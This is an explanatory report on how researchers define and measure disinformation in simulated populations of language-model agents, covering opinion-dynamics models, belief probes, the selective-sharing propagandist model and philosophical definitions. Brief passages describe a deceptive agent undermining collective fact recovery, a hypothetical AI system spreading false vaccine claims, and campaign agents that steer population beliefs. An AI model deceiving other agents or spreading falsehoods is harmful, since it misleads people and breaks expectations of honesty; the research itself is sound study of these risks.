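# Population-level outcome measures for disinformation in simulated agent societies

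## What a simulated agent society is and what can be measured in it

A simulated agent society is a computer experiment in which many copies of a language model, each playing a different person, read one another's messages and write their own over repeated rounds. Researchers use these societies to study how opinions form and spread, and how a persuasion campaign affects a population whose members also talk among themselves. Disinformation usually means false content that someone spreads in order to mislead. A simulation also lets researchers define it by its effects on the population that receives it. That definition requires measuring the effects, and what researchers can measure depends on how the simulation runs and what it records.

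van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define an agent of this sort as a language model plus a "harness": ordinary program code that builds the prompt, calls the model, processes the answer and keeps track of the agent's state. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Whatever an agent believes in round ten therefore has to sit somewhere in the text that the harness puts in front of the model in round ten. An agent population is a set of such agents, together with a network that fixes who reads whom.

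### How a run proceeds

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version with ten agents. At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about a topic such as global warming, and the other read it and wrote a reaction. A second model converted that reaction into a number from -2 to 2, and the program added the exchange to both agents' memories. Later designs let every agent read and write in every round. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) describes one of these in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

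Each of Nasim and Fay's 30 agents first receives a persona: an age band, an occupation, a location, a news habit and a writing style. The persona says nothing about opinions or gullibility. The agent is then assigned a starting stance on one claim, from -1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance). It sees the stance only as a phrase, for instance that it is sceptical of the claim, and writes a short opinion to match in its own voice. Nasim and Fay assign the stances because, when agents chose their own opening opinions in a pilot, every persona hedged and every opinion scored exactly 0, leaving no disagreement in the population.

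Each agent in the network follows four others, chosen at random, and reads what they write. Following is one-way, so audience sizes vary. Some agents have as many as ten readers, and six of the 600 agents across the study's twenty networks have none.

In every round, the harness gives each agent its persona, its current opinion, the current opinions of the four agents it follows, any campaign message addressed to it, and its starting opinion, which serves as an anchor. The model then rewrites the agent's opinion in at most 80 tokens (words or pieces of words). All agents revise from the same snapshot of opinions, so an agent's followers see its new opinion one round later. In this report, a campaign is a set of messages or agents that someone adds to a population to move its beliefs, whether or not the content is false. Nasim and Fay use two campaign agents, one arguing for the claim and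 one against it. The campaign lasts 25 rounds and is followed by eight rounds without it.

The program writes every opinion, every campaign message and every list of recipients to a log. After the run, a stance probe, which is a separate model from a different family, reads the log and assigns a stance to each written opinion. The probe recovered the assigned starting stances with a correlation of 0.97. Because it works on the log, it cannot affect the simulation, and anyone who distrusts it can apply another probe to the same texts.

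A run is one complete simulation from a fixed starting state. Researchers average over runs because thirty agents who have been reading each other for 33 rounds are not thirty independent observations. Agents' stances also shift without a campaign, so Nasim and Fay pair each campaign run with a no-campaign run that has the same agents, network and starting stances.

Other designs feed the measurement back into the simulation. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the program questions each agent after every round, and the agent's current belief score determines part of its persona text. A measurement error in one round can therefore affect what the agent does in the next.

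### Numerical opinion models

The field of opinion dynamics is much older than language models. Its classical models represent each agent as a single number and update that number with a line of arithmetic. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) puts the main models into a common notation, in which $x_i(t)$ is the stance of agent $i$ in round $t$ and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$ (itself included). The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1.

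In the DeGroot model an agent moves to the weighted average of the stances it attends to:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor. The agent gives weight $g_i$, between 0 and 1, to the stance it started with, and only the remainder to the average:

$$x_i(t+1)=g_i\,x_i(0)+(1-g_i)\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Under bounded confidence the agent averages only over agents whose stances lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own:

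$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad I_i(t)=\{\,j:|x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) recounts that Krause and Hegselmann arrived at bounded confidence independently of Deffuant and colleagues. This formula is Krause and Hegselmann's. In the model by Deffuant and colleagues, agents meet in pairs.

Suppose an agent starts at 0.8 and reads two others, one at 0.4 and one at -0.8, with equal weight on all three. DeGroot averaging moves it to about 0.13 in one step. With an anchor weight of 0.3, it moves to about 0.33. With a confidence distance of 0.5, it ignores the agent at -0.8 and moves only to 0.6.

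The models also differ in their long-run behavior. Hegselmann and Krause show that DeGroot agents always reach consensus if, after enough rounds, any two agents both give some weight, directly or through others, to a third. Friedkin–Johnsen agents generally settle into lasting disagreement unless the anchored agents started out agreeing. Bounded confidence can split a population into clusters that no longer influence each other.

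A language-model population has no such formula. The agents read arguments, and nobody specifies how much weight an agent should give each neighbor or at what distance it should ignore them. The content of a message can therefore matter, which is impossible when messages are numbers, but the researcher has to infer the update rule from the agents' behavior.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tried to do this by fitting the classical models to conversations among 30 agents, using three families of language model and three topics (climate change, vaccines and gun control). DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen both predicted new runs rather badly. What helped was a further term, a pull towards one fixed opinion $b$ that all the agents share. With $W$ for the matrix of weights and $x(t)$ for the list of all stances, the extended model is

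$$x(t+1)=\lambda_{\text{avg}}\,W x(t)+\lambda_0\,x(0)+\lambda_b\,b,\qquad \lambda_{\text{avg}}+\lambda_0+\lambda_b=1$$

The extra term cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Giving like-minded neighbors more weight, a softer version of bounded confidence, changed the error by a few percent at most. The fitted weight on the starting opinion never rose above 0.04, even though the prompts repeated each agent's assigned stance. Probine and colleagues caution that $b$ may reflect the model's training but may also include effects of the prompt or of the method that scores stances.

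Nasim and Fay's experiment also indicates that an anchor in a prompt works differently from an anchor in an equation. They replayed the logged campaign deliveries on a numerical population with the same networks and starting stances, which combined bounded confidence with an anchor of 0.3. In that population, the anchor removed nearly all of the campaigns' effect within the eight quiet rounds. The language-model agents also had their starting opinions in the prompt, but on the same claim the effect persisted.

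### Messages, exposure, sharing and belief

A simulation can record the messages that agents produce, the messages each agent sees (exposure), the messages it passes on (sharing), and what it comes to think of a claim (belief). Most studies record only some of these, and it is easy to mistake a measure of one for a measure of another.

Messages are the simplest to record, because they are the raw output of the run. One of Nasim and Fay's runs produces 1,020 opinions from the population and at most 50 campaign messages. Almost everything an agent reads therefore comes from other ordinary agents, and it can encounter a campaign's argument in their words.

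Measuring exposure requires a record of what was delivered to each agent. The simulator in *Belief Cascades* stores the author, receiver, route and surrounding thread of each item an agent sees. This record distinguishes agents that read the persuader directly from those that saw the same position in a peer's repost. On a real platform, a message can be delivered without being read. The designer of a simulation decides whether this can happen, and Nasim and Fay have every agent read every message addressed to it. Exposure matters partly because repetition alone can make people rate a statement as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested for this effect in models that read a series of tweets as simulated social media users, and found that its size and type varied from model to model. A count of exposures therefore cannot be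 used as a measure of belief change, at least not across models.

An agent may share a post for many reasons. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulates 1,000 agents who learn how many of the accounts they follow have shared a post, then decide whether to share it themselves. When one of three followed accounts had shared, agents passed on a post about the right to own a gun with probability 0.82, and each of three other political posts with probability 0.23 or less. The 0.82 does not establish that agents agreed with the post, because the prompt told them to maximize engagement and the experiment recorded only exposure and sharing, not what they thought about guns.

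Belief is the hardest of the four to get at, and the studies go about it in quite different ways:

- A separate model or rule scores the agent's text, as in Nasim and Fay's probe and the classifier that Chuang and colleagues used.
- The agent states a number itself. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), agents see their neighbors' ratings and reasons and then rate the statement from 0 to 4, so the measurement is also part of the conversation.
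- The program puts a multiple-choice question to the agent and reads the probabilities the model gives to the answers. *Belief Cascades* uses seven options and takes $b=\sum_{k=1}^{7}p_k\,(k-1)/6$, where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. An agent torn between two answers gets a value between them.
- The program holds the belief as a number outside the language model and updates it by a fixed rule.

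In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), each agent has a credence, the probability it gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. One model turns the speaker's credence into an utterance, and another converts the utterance back into a number $e$. The listener's credence $b$ then moves part of the way towards $e$, in essence to $(1-\eta)b+\eta e$, where $\eta$ is small for a stubborn agent. Since the program stores the speaker's credence, it can compare it with $e$ to check how accurately the utterance conveyed it.

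In all four models tested, the number read back from each utterance tracked the speaker's credence closely (correlations of 0.94 to 0.97). The remaining errors could still be biased in one direction, though, and that bias builds up among agents who believe whatever they hear. Akbar and colleagues ran populations of 20 very pliable agents whose credences averaged 0.50 at the start, where theory predicts a consensus near 0.50. With GPT-5.4, the agents ended near 0.50. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 they ended at 0.15, and with Llama 4 Scout at 0.01, because small one-sided errors in writing and reading opinions accumulated over the rounds. Someone who had only the transcripts would probably report that support for the claim had collapsed and look for an argument that caused it.

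An agent's beliefs can also change without its posts showing it. In *Belief Cascades*, agents targeted for persuasion rarely stated in their posts the shifts that the probe detected. Nasim and Fay's design cannot show this gap because one text serves as both the agent's private belief and its public post, so an agent cannot keep quiet or post something it doesn't believe.

The gap between belief and sharing is also worth recording. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared people's survey answers about false claims with answers from language models given the same people's profiles. Among the people, the rank correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.61 for public health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics. Among the simulated respondents, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. These were individual surveys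 with no network, and whether simulated agents resemble humans is a larger question, but the result suggests that sharing will look like a better proxy for belief in a simulation than it is among people.

### A ten-agent example

An invented population of ten agents, each with a stance on one false claim, illustrates how the measures of belief behave. The agents go through three runs from the same starting stances, one without a campaign and two with different campaigns. The table also gives each stance as a credence, calculated as (stance + 1) / 2.

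| State | Stances of the ten agents | Same states as credences |
|---|---|---|
| Start | two each at -0.8, -0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 | two each at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
| End, no campaign | five at -0.4, five at 0 | five at 0.3, five at 0.5 |
| End, outcome A (with a campaign) | five at 0.2, five at 0.6 | five at 0.6, five at 0.8 |
| End, outcome B (with another campaign) | five at -1, five at 0.6 | five at 0, five at 0.8 |

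Since the claim is false, an agent at -1 is exactly right. Without outside influence, none of the three numerical rules could move any of the ten agents there, because no agent starts below -0.8 and an average never falls outside the range of the values that go into it. Outcome B needs either outside influence or agents that do something other than take averages.

The table contains only beliefs. It does not show which agent moved where, who read whom, or whether anyone passed a message on, so measuring reach or cascades will require data beyond these forty stances.

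## Why the falsity of single messages does not settle the matter

Most definitions of disinformation classify each message by what it claims and what its sender intended. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines disinformation as "the dissemination of deliberately false information". Saez-Trumper (2019), in *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia*, describes a common scheme based on truth and intent. False content shared with bad intent is disinformation, false content whose sender may have meant no harm is misinformation, and true content shared to cause harm is malinformation. Other researchers do not require the content to be false. Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024), in *Misleading Ourselves*, define disinformation as false or misleading information spread intentionally for political, financial or reputational gain.

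A researcher can apply these message-level definitions by looking at a message's content, intent or function, without knowing what happened to the people who received it. This is convenient in a simulation because the experimenter writes the campaign, or the instructions for it, and can label every campaign message before the first round.

### Fallis's revision

In *What Is Disinformation?*, Fallis (2015) tested definitions of disinformation against cases. A definition fails if it includes something that plainly isn't disinformation or excludes something that plainly is. It should exclude honest mistakes, such as the *Chicago Tribune* headline that Dewey had defeated Truman, which accidentally misled many readers.

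Requiring disinformation to be false excludes true messages that mislead. When pursuers who did not recognize Saint Athanasius asked him where Athanasius was, he truthfully answered "Not far away", and they did not realize they were talking to him. A television commercial accurately showed one roach killer beating a rival brand, but the roaches came from a strain bred to resist the rival's poison. Politicians mislead in much the same way when they stress only the convenient facts. Fallis calls this true disinformation and suspects that it may be more common than the false kind, because misleading people carries less stigma than lying to them and is harder to prove.

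Requiring an intention to mislead would also exclude cases that Fallis counts as disinformation. Educators once put up a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise, so that students could practise spotting inaccurate pages. They did not want to fool anyone, but the site would have been useless if everyone could see that it was fake. Fallis calls this side-effect disinformation. He also describes adaptive disinformation, which needs no intention at all. Some birds and squirrels give alarm calls when no predator is near and eat the food that the others leave behind, although they probably have no notion of a false belief. A human example is a website that promotes a conspiracy theory. Its writers may believe every word, and they keep publishing because the theory attracts readers who find it convincing.

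In all these cases, it is no accident that people are misled. Fallis therefore defines disinformation as "misleading information that has the function of misleading". Information is misleading if it is likely to create false beliefs. It can acquire the function of misleading by design, as a chair is designed to be sat on, or by selection, as the heart was preserved because it pumps blood. This definition drops the requirement of falsity but still classifies single messages. A message needs only the tendency to mislead, so a plausible lie that happens to fool nobody still counts.

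### The argument from true messages

If a true message can mislead one reader, true messages can presumably mislead many. A more surprising claim is that a population can become nearly certain of something false when every message it received was true and honestly gathered, and every member reasoned correctly from the messages at face value. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Evidence on a hard question is noisy, so some honest tests of a true claim come out against it.
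2. Someone who sees all the results can pass on the unfavourable ones and leave out the rest, without altering a single figure.
3. What a careful reasoner should conclude depends on all the evidence it has, and a sample with too many unfavourable results points the wrong way.
4. The recipients treat the results they receive as though nobody had selected them.

Recipients will come to believe the false conclusion if the selected results outweigh everything else they receive. The premises about noise and selection are hard to dispute where the evidence is statistical, and the third premise is ordinary probability. The assumption most open to question is that recipients make no allowance for selection.

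### The selective-sharing model

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, turned this argument into a simulation. They had in mind the tobacco industry, which in the 1950s promoted independent research that suited it. In 1954, its research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The simulated agents are Bayesian learners rather than language models. Each one holds a credence and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

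Scientists choose between two treatments, A and B. They all know that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, with probability $0.5+\epsilon$, but they know only that its success rate is either $0.5+\epsilon$ or $0.5-\epsilon$. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, scientists whose credence is above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, while the others use A, which gives them no new evidence about B. All of them then update on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. The network is either a ring, where each scientist has two neighbours, or complete, where every scientist sees everyone's results.

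The policy makers start sceptical, with credences drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. They run no tests and influence nobody. Each hears results directly from some of the scientists and updates on them by Bayes' rule. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and, in each round, sends the policy makers only those in which B appeared worse than A. The propagandist cannot invent a result and has no contact with the scientists.

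A run ends when the scientists reach a consensus, with either all of them favouring A or all having a credence above 0.99 that B is better. Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the number of trials in a test from 1 to 1,000, and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.7. They ran each setting 1,000 times and averaged the policy makers' final credences over the runs in which the scientists reached the correct consensus, discarding at most 10% of the runs.

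The policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists but ended up largely right when there was no propagandist. In many settings with a propagandist, they were nearly certain that A was better when every scientist was more than 99% sure that B was.

### A worked example

Suppose that B succeeds 55% of the time and each test has ten trials. About 26% of honest tests will then show four successes or fewer. The policy maker must decide whether B's success rate is 55% or 45%. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence. A report of $s$ successes in $n$ trials multiplies the odds that B is better by

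$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{2s-n}$$

For a report of four successes in ten, the exponent is -2 and the multiplier is about 0.67. A policy maker with a credence of 0.4 has odds of 2 to 3. Five such reports multiply those odds by about 0.134, lowering them to 0.09 and the credence to 0.08.

Now suppose that these five tests were among twenty, and that the other fifteen averaged six successes each. The twenty tests together had 110 successes in 200 trials, or 55%. The policy maker's final credence depends on how much of this record they receive and what they know about how that part was selected.

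| What the policy maker receives | Credence that B is better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| One report of four successes in ten | 0.31 |
| Five reports of four successes in ten | 0.08 |
| All twenty tests | 0.97 |
| Ten tests directly from scientists, with 55 successes in all, plus the propagandist's five | 0.40 |
| The five reports, knowing that there were twenty tests and that the sender forwards every result of four or fewer | 0.97 |

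The last row shows how much the result depends on recipients ignoring selection. If the sender forwards every result of four or fewer successes, the fifteen missing tests must each have shown at least five. A test does so 74% of the time if B is the better treatment and only 50% of the time if it is the worse one, so together the missing reports are strong evidence for B. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might adjust their updating in a similar way, but leave this to future work. In practice, recipients seldom know how many studies there were, and propagandists often pose as disinterested experts or are credentialed scientists.

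The row with ten direct reports shows the two influences cancelling exactly. Weatherall and colleagues describe the contest as a tug of war and approximate a policy maker's credence $B_t$ in round $t$ by

$$B_{t+1}=Y_P\,Y_S\,B_t$$

where $Y_S$, the average effect of the scientists, is always above 1, and $Y_P$, the average effect of the propagandist, is always below 1. If the product is below 1, a long scientific debate harms the policy makers, because each further round gives the propagandist more material. If it is above 1, extra rounds help them.

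Policy makers are harder for the propagandist to deceive when they hear from more scientists directly or when the treatments differ more. Larger tests usually help too. If a treatment succeeds 55% of the time, about 13% of 100-trial tests show a success rate below half, compared with fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-trial tests. But adding scientists often does not help. If a policy maker still hears from the same number of them, the larger community only gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

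Some of the effect comes from repetition. A policy maker may hear an unfavourable result from the scientist who produced it and again from the propagandist, and count it twice. Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without double counting and found similar but weaker effects, particularly for policy makers who heard from many scientists.

They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who has no wish to mislead anyone and is the policy makers' only source. In each round, the journalist reports one randomly chosen result in favour of B and one in favour of A, reusing an old result if the round produced none for one side. The policy makers' beliefs were never more accurate under this balanced reporting than when the journalist reported two results picked at random or all the results, and for many settings they were much less accurate. The beliefs still moved towards the truth,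 but far more slowly.

In the ten-trial example, leaving aside tests that split five to five, a favourable test averages about 6.8 successes and an unfavourable one about 3.5. A balanced pair, one of each, therefore averages about 10.3 successes in twenty trials, compared with 11 for two tests picked at random. Beliefs move according to the excess over ten, and balance removes about three quarters of that excess.

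The model shows that true messages can be enough to mislead a population. It is less informative about societies in which people influence one another, because its policy makers never talk among themselves. The propagandist misleads each one separately, and would mislead a single policy maker in the same way. Discussion might help them notice the missing studies, or it might spread the error to people the propagandist never reached.

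### Facts and the frames that give them meaning

Everyone in the model agrees on what a test result means, whereas in public life people often have to work out together what an event is evidence of, which researchers call collective sensemaking. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019) argue in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* that disinformation is better understood as a campaign than as a quality of one piece of information. They draw on Bittman, a former practitioner of disinformation who defected to the United States in 1968. He held that an effective campaign needs a core of plausible, verifiable information, and that many of the people who spread its messages do not know they are taking part. Starbird and colleagues therefore consider the truth of the separate pieces less important than how they fit together.

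Prochaska and colleagues developed the idea from about 1,000 tweets on ten rumours from the 2020 and 2022 US elections. In Maricopa County, Arizona, Sharpie pens bled through ballots in 2020. In 2022, tabulation machines there rejected some ballots, and election workers told voters to put these in a box to be counted elsewhere. Both events were real, but many people online took them as signs of deliberate fraud or of a plot against conservative voters. The ink did not invalidate votes, and the box was part of the normal procedure.

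To explain this, Prochaska and colleagues use the notion of a frame, the structure a person uses to understand new facts. They propose that a community's frames depend on a "deep story", a broad account of its situation based more on feeling and experience than on confirmable facts. A campaign that shapes the deep story can mislead people about many later events, even ones they report accurately. In 2022, politicians and influencers made explicit claims of fraud far less often than in 2020 and left the interpretation to their audiences.

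Starbird has since said, in a University of Washington account of her work (2026), that both faulty frames and false evidence mislead people. An article in Gettysburg Connection on research into election rumours goes further and attributes most misleading rumours to misinterpretation and mischaracterization rather than to false or manipulated evidence.

Prochaska and colleagues conclude that the truth value of a rumour does not matter if the real target is people's understanding of it, but their evidence does not fully support this. The tweets record how people interpreted events, not whether anyone changed their mind, and the team chose the rumours for their salience. False statements had also helped to build the frame, since the 2020 campaign included hundreds of false and misleading claims, among them that Democrats were using mail-in ballots to commit fraud. The Maricopa cases do show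 that a fact-checker who took the 2022 stories one at a time could have found many of them accurate and still missed the source of the error.

Language-model agents also infer connections that their evidence does not establish. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave agents sets of posts built from truthful material about six news events and asked whether the posts supported a rumour that no single post established. They tested 1,090 rumours on 14 models, running each combination five times. In 12 of the models, agents accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one example, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of hostages in a café, and an agent concluded there were 13 hostages. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the majority of five agents decided, and when a further model reviewed their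 reports together with the original posts.

The rumours were unconfirmed and some may have been true, so Hu and colleagues measured unsupported belief, which was not necessarily false. The five agents also worked separately, so the experiment tested pooled judgements and not a society. Hu and colleagues also found that valid evidence produced similar patterns of response in artificial worlds where they knew which conclusions the posts supported. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a change in belief alone whether someone has misled the agents or informed them.

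Falsity still matters. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), language-model agents each held part of the evidence about a fact and could recover the fact by talking to one another, provided that all of them were honest. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence was enough to substantially undermine the recovery, and honest agents could keep relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Content can mislead a population without being false, but false content may be especially effective at it.

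### Can a message-level definition be repaired?

A defender of message-level definitions can rightly reply to the argument from true messages that each of the propagandist's reports is misleading even though it is true. A single report lowers the policy maker's credence in a true claim from 0.40 to 0.31, and the propagandist chose it for that effect. Fallis counts selective emphasis as true disinformation, so every one of these reports qualifies under his definition. The argument therefore defeats only definitions that require falsity, and it gives no reason to include population-level effects in the definition.

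This seems right as a point about the word "disinformation", but the repaired definition requires information that the message does not contain. The same report of four successes in ten is honest science when the scientist sends it and disinformation when the propagandist does. Fallis accepts this consequence and compares disinformation to a genuine Van Gogh. A perfect copy could look identical to the painting but would lack the right history.

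Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, find the dependence on senders' intentions more troublesome. One of their examples is the statement that the *Lancet* published an article linking autism and vaccines, which is accurate but omits that the journal retracted the article in 2010 and that hundreds of later studies failed to replicate its findings. Under the usual scheme, the statement is malinformation when the sender means to mislead and misinformation when the sender is sincere, but either sender may mislead a reader in the same way. Fallis's notion of function does not rely on each sender's intentions, but Weatherall and O'Connor object that it may then count as disinformation the false vaccine claims that worried parents exchange in good faith, since such messages can be well suited to misleading people. They doubt that sharp definitions are the best way to organize the subject.

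Whether a report misleads also depends on what else the reader has seen. A reader who has seen only the other fifteen tests would think B succeeds 60% of the time, and adding the propagandist's five corrects that figure to the true 55%. Judging whether those five reports are likely to create a false belief therefore requires knowing what other evidence the audience has.

The repaired definition excludes the fair-minded journalist, who does not intend to mislead, and nothing in the model rewards misleading reports. Fallis considers widening his definition to cover information that keeps people from forming true beliefs, but doing so would still have to be the information's function. Simion goes further and defines disinformation by the generation of ignorance. The journalist's reports probably shouldn't be called disinformation, but they still leave the policy makers less accurate than a full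 report would have. A study that only labelled messages would record no disinformation and miss this loss of accuracy.

The repaired definition is easier to apply in a simulation than on a real platform, because the simulation's log can record which results existed, which ones the propagandist selected and who received them. Labelling messages as disinformation still would not measure the damage. In three rows of the table, the propagandist sends the same five disinformation messages, but the policy maker ends with a credence of 0.08, 0.40 or 0.97.

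## Defining disinformation by its effect on a population

One might define disinformation by the harm it does if the same five reports can ruin a policy maker's judgement in one setting and do no harm in another. The philosopher Mona Simion defends a definition of this kind. *What's Going On?* (Abath 2025) adopts a version in which content is disinformation in a context if it has "a disposition to generate or increase ignorance" there under normal conditions.

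Content generates ignorance if it takes knowledge away from people, blocks their way to it or leaves them further from it. It may do so by producing a false belief. It may also give people a misleading reason to doubt something they know, or make them anxious about remote possibilities of error. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami, in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance*, express the condition as an inequality. For a true proposition $p$, content $r$ is disinformation for an audience if

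$$\Pr(p\mid r)<\Pr(p)$$

The probabilities measure how strongly the audience's available evidence supports $p$, which may differ from how confident the audience feels. Content can therefore disinform people who already reject a truth by weakening the evidence that might have changed their minds.

Simion does not require disinformation to be false or intended to mislead, and she drops Fallis's requirement that it have the function of misleading. She gives two cases to show why. In one, a black-box AI system, whose workings its makers cannot follow, learns to spread false claims about Covid vaccines. Nobody intended this or benefits from it, so the claims do not have the function of misleading either. In the other, a trusted village journalist who is far too impressed by any scientific disagreement reports on local television that scientists disagree about climate change and vaccine safety.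 The report is true, because a few scientists do disagree, but it makes the villagers hesitate to believe the experts they hear. Simion counts both cases as disinformation and thinks a definition that excludes the journalist's report fails.

Her definition takes the audience's evidence into account, but it is only partly collective because it applies to one unit of content at a time, comparing the audience's evidence with and without it. In a population whose members talk to each other, much of a message's effect may come from what its readers tell other people, which depends on the network and on everything else in circulation. The definition also does not measure how large the effect is or how many people it reaches, so a post that slightly weakens one reader's evidence and a broadcast that turns a whole country against a vaccine both satisfy the inequality. Because the inequality requires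 a true proposition, it does not apply to a campaign that divides people over a question of values.

Rambod and colleagues object that the definition covers too much. Their main example is an accurate message about the safety of the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) that leaves some sceptical parents more convinced that the vaccine causes autism. The message increases these parents' ignorance, so Simion would have to call it disinformation.

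This objection conflates evidence with belief. An accurate safety study strengthens the parents' evidence that the vaccine is safe, even if the study makes them less confident of this. Simion could add that parents who respond this way are not reasoning in normal conditions. But most simulations record what agents believe, not what their evidence supports. A researcher who puts measured credences into the inequality cannot use this defence, so an accurate study that backfires counts as disinformation.

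### Practices, contents and targets

Hayward (2021), in *Conceptualizing Disinformation*, moves further away from defining disinformation by the single message, describing it as a function or effect of certain communicative practices rather than a bad sort of information. People in conversation normally rely on one another to be truthful, relevant and informative enough. Disinformers exploit this reliance and break these norms whenever it suits their objective. In a conversation, a suspicious listener can ask the speaker to spell out a hint, and then check the claim. Hayward points out that this is much harder with a public campaign, where organised camps accuse each other and it may be unclear who speaks for whom.

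A practice's function can differ from its effect, as one of Hayward's own examples indicates. Martin Herz, who wrote propaganda leaflets for the Allies in the Second World War, found that German soldiers laughed at the true claim that American captors gave their prisoners eggs for breakfast. The claim discredited the rest of the leaflet, so he learned to leave it out. Anyone studying the practice would find a propagandist suppressing a fact, but if the rest of the leaflet was accurate, the omission may have left its readers better informed.

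El Mawas, in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, traces much of the trouble with existing definitions to a failure to separate what people communicate from the act of communicating it. He takes the minimal aim of communicating information to be accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods, and defines three things by reference to it:

- Misinformation as content is content with a high capacity, in a given context, to undermine this aim for a given audience.
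- Misinformation as activity is the act of communicating such content without intending to undermine the aim.
- Disinformation as activity is the act of communicating such content with that intention.

In Simion's examples, the AI system therefore spreads misinformation as content, whatever anyone intended. The journalist misinforms the villagers with true content that suggests something false, but does not disinform them.

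This division suits simulations, where researchers can use outcome measurements to assess the content's capacity and can usually find the intention in the campaign agents' instructions. But El Mawas defines the harm for individual receivers, because he takes their judgements to be disinformation's ultimate target. His definitions therefore don't cover population properties that a single receiver cannot have, such as polarization.

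*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines "programmable collective belief control" as the capacity to design interventions that "predictably shift population-level belief distributions toward target configurations". A belief distribution records how many people hold each position. "Predictably" excludes interventions that succeed by luck, and "target" implies that the designer wants a particular result.

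This definition covers influence in general, because it has no condition about truth or harm. He and colleagues include public health agencies and advertisers among the designers, and a successful vaccination campaign would demonstrate the capacity as clearly as a successful smear campaign. A definition of disinformation also needs some account of what makes a shift bad.

### A general schema

These accounts suggest a common form for a collective-effect definition, which decides whether something is disinformation from what the messages together do to a population. The schema that follows is a reconstruction and not any one author's proposal. Let $M$ be a harm measure, a number that researchers calculate from the state of the population and that rises as things get worse. A campaign $D$ is disinformation for a population, relative to $M$, if

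$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid D]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid\text{no }D]\ \ge\ d$$

where $d$ is a margin greater than zero. The expected values are averages over many runs, since a population of language-model agents can end differently each time it starts from the same state. $D$ can be any set of messages that a researcher could take out of the simulation, including a rumour that nobody planned.

To apply the inequality, a user must first choose the harm measure, the comparison, the margin, the time of measurement and whether to require agency, and any of these choices can reverse the result.

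In the ten-agent example, which campaign counts as disinformation depends on $M$. Suppose that each ending is the average result of many runs. The average credence in the false claim is 0.40 without a campaign, 0.70 in outcome A and 0.40 in outcome B. If $M$ is average credence in the false claim, the campaign behind outcome A is disinformation and the one behind outcome B is not. If $M$ is the variance of stances, which measures how widely they spread, the figures are 0.04 without a campaign, 0.04 in outcome A and 0.64 in outcome B, so only the campaign behind outcome B is disinformation.

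El Mawas gives reasons to expect disagreement about harm. Someone who spread a false story about Emmanuel Macron during the 2017 French election may have wanted only to help Marine Le Pen, or may have believed that the republic's survival depended on her. A definition based on effects does not require knowing the motive, but its user still has to decide what counts as damage. Political elites sometimes tell a "noble lie" to preserve social harmony. Such a lie could make people less divided but their beliefs less accurate, so a measure of polarization would improve while a measure of error got worse.

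It also matters which claims $M$ covers. El Mawas imagines a source that is almost always reliable but lies to cover up a mistake, because its audience would otherwise turn to much worse sources. The lie makes the audience less accurate about the mistake and possibly more accurate about everything else.

"No $D$" can also mean several things. In outcome A, average credence in the false claim rose by 0.20 from its starting value of 0.50, but ended 0.30 higher than in the run without a campaign. With a margin of 0.25, the campaign counts as disinformation only when compared with the no-campaign run. The choice of comparison matters even more for the fair-minded journalist in the selective-sharing model, whose balanced reports helped compared with silence but did harm compared with a full account.

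Simion's inequality has no margin, so any weakening of the evidence for a truth counts as disinformation. In a simulation, tiny accidental differences between runs would then count too. But no single margin suits every population. A rise of 0.01 in average credence is equivalent to a change of 0.1 in one member of a group of ten, but in a population of a million it is equivalent to ten thousand people going from complete disbelief to complete belief.

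Measurements taken at different times can differ because effects fade. In He and colleagues' simulations, a shift in opinion mostly disappeared when the campaign agents left early, but part of it persisted when they stayed longer. The two campaigns would look much more alike if measured on the day the agents left than if measured later.

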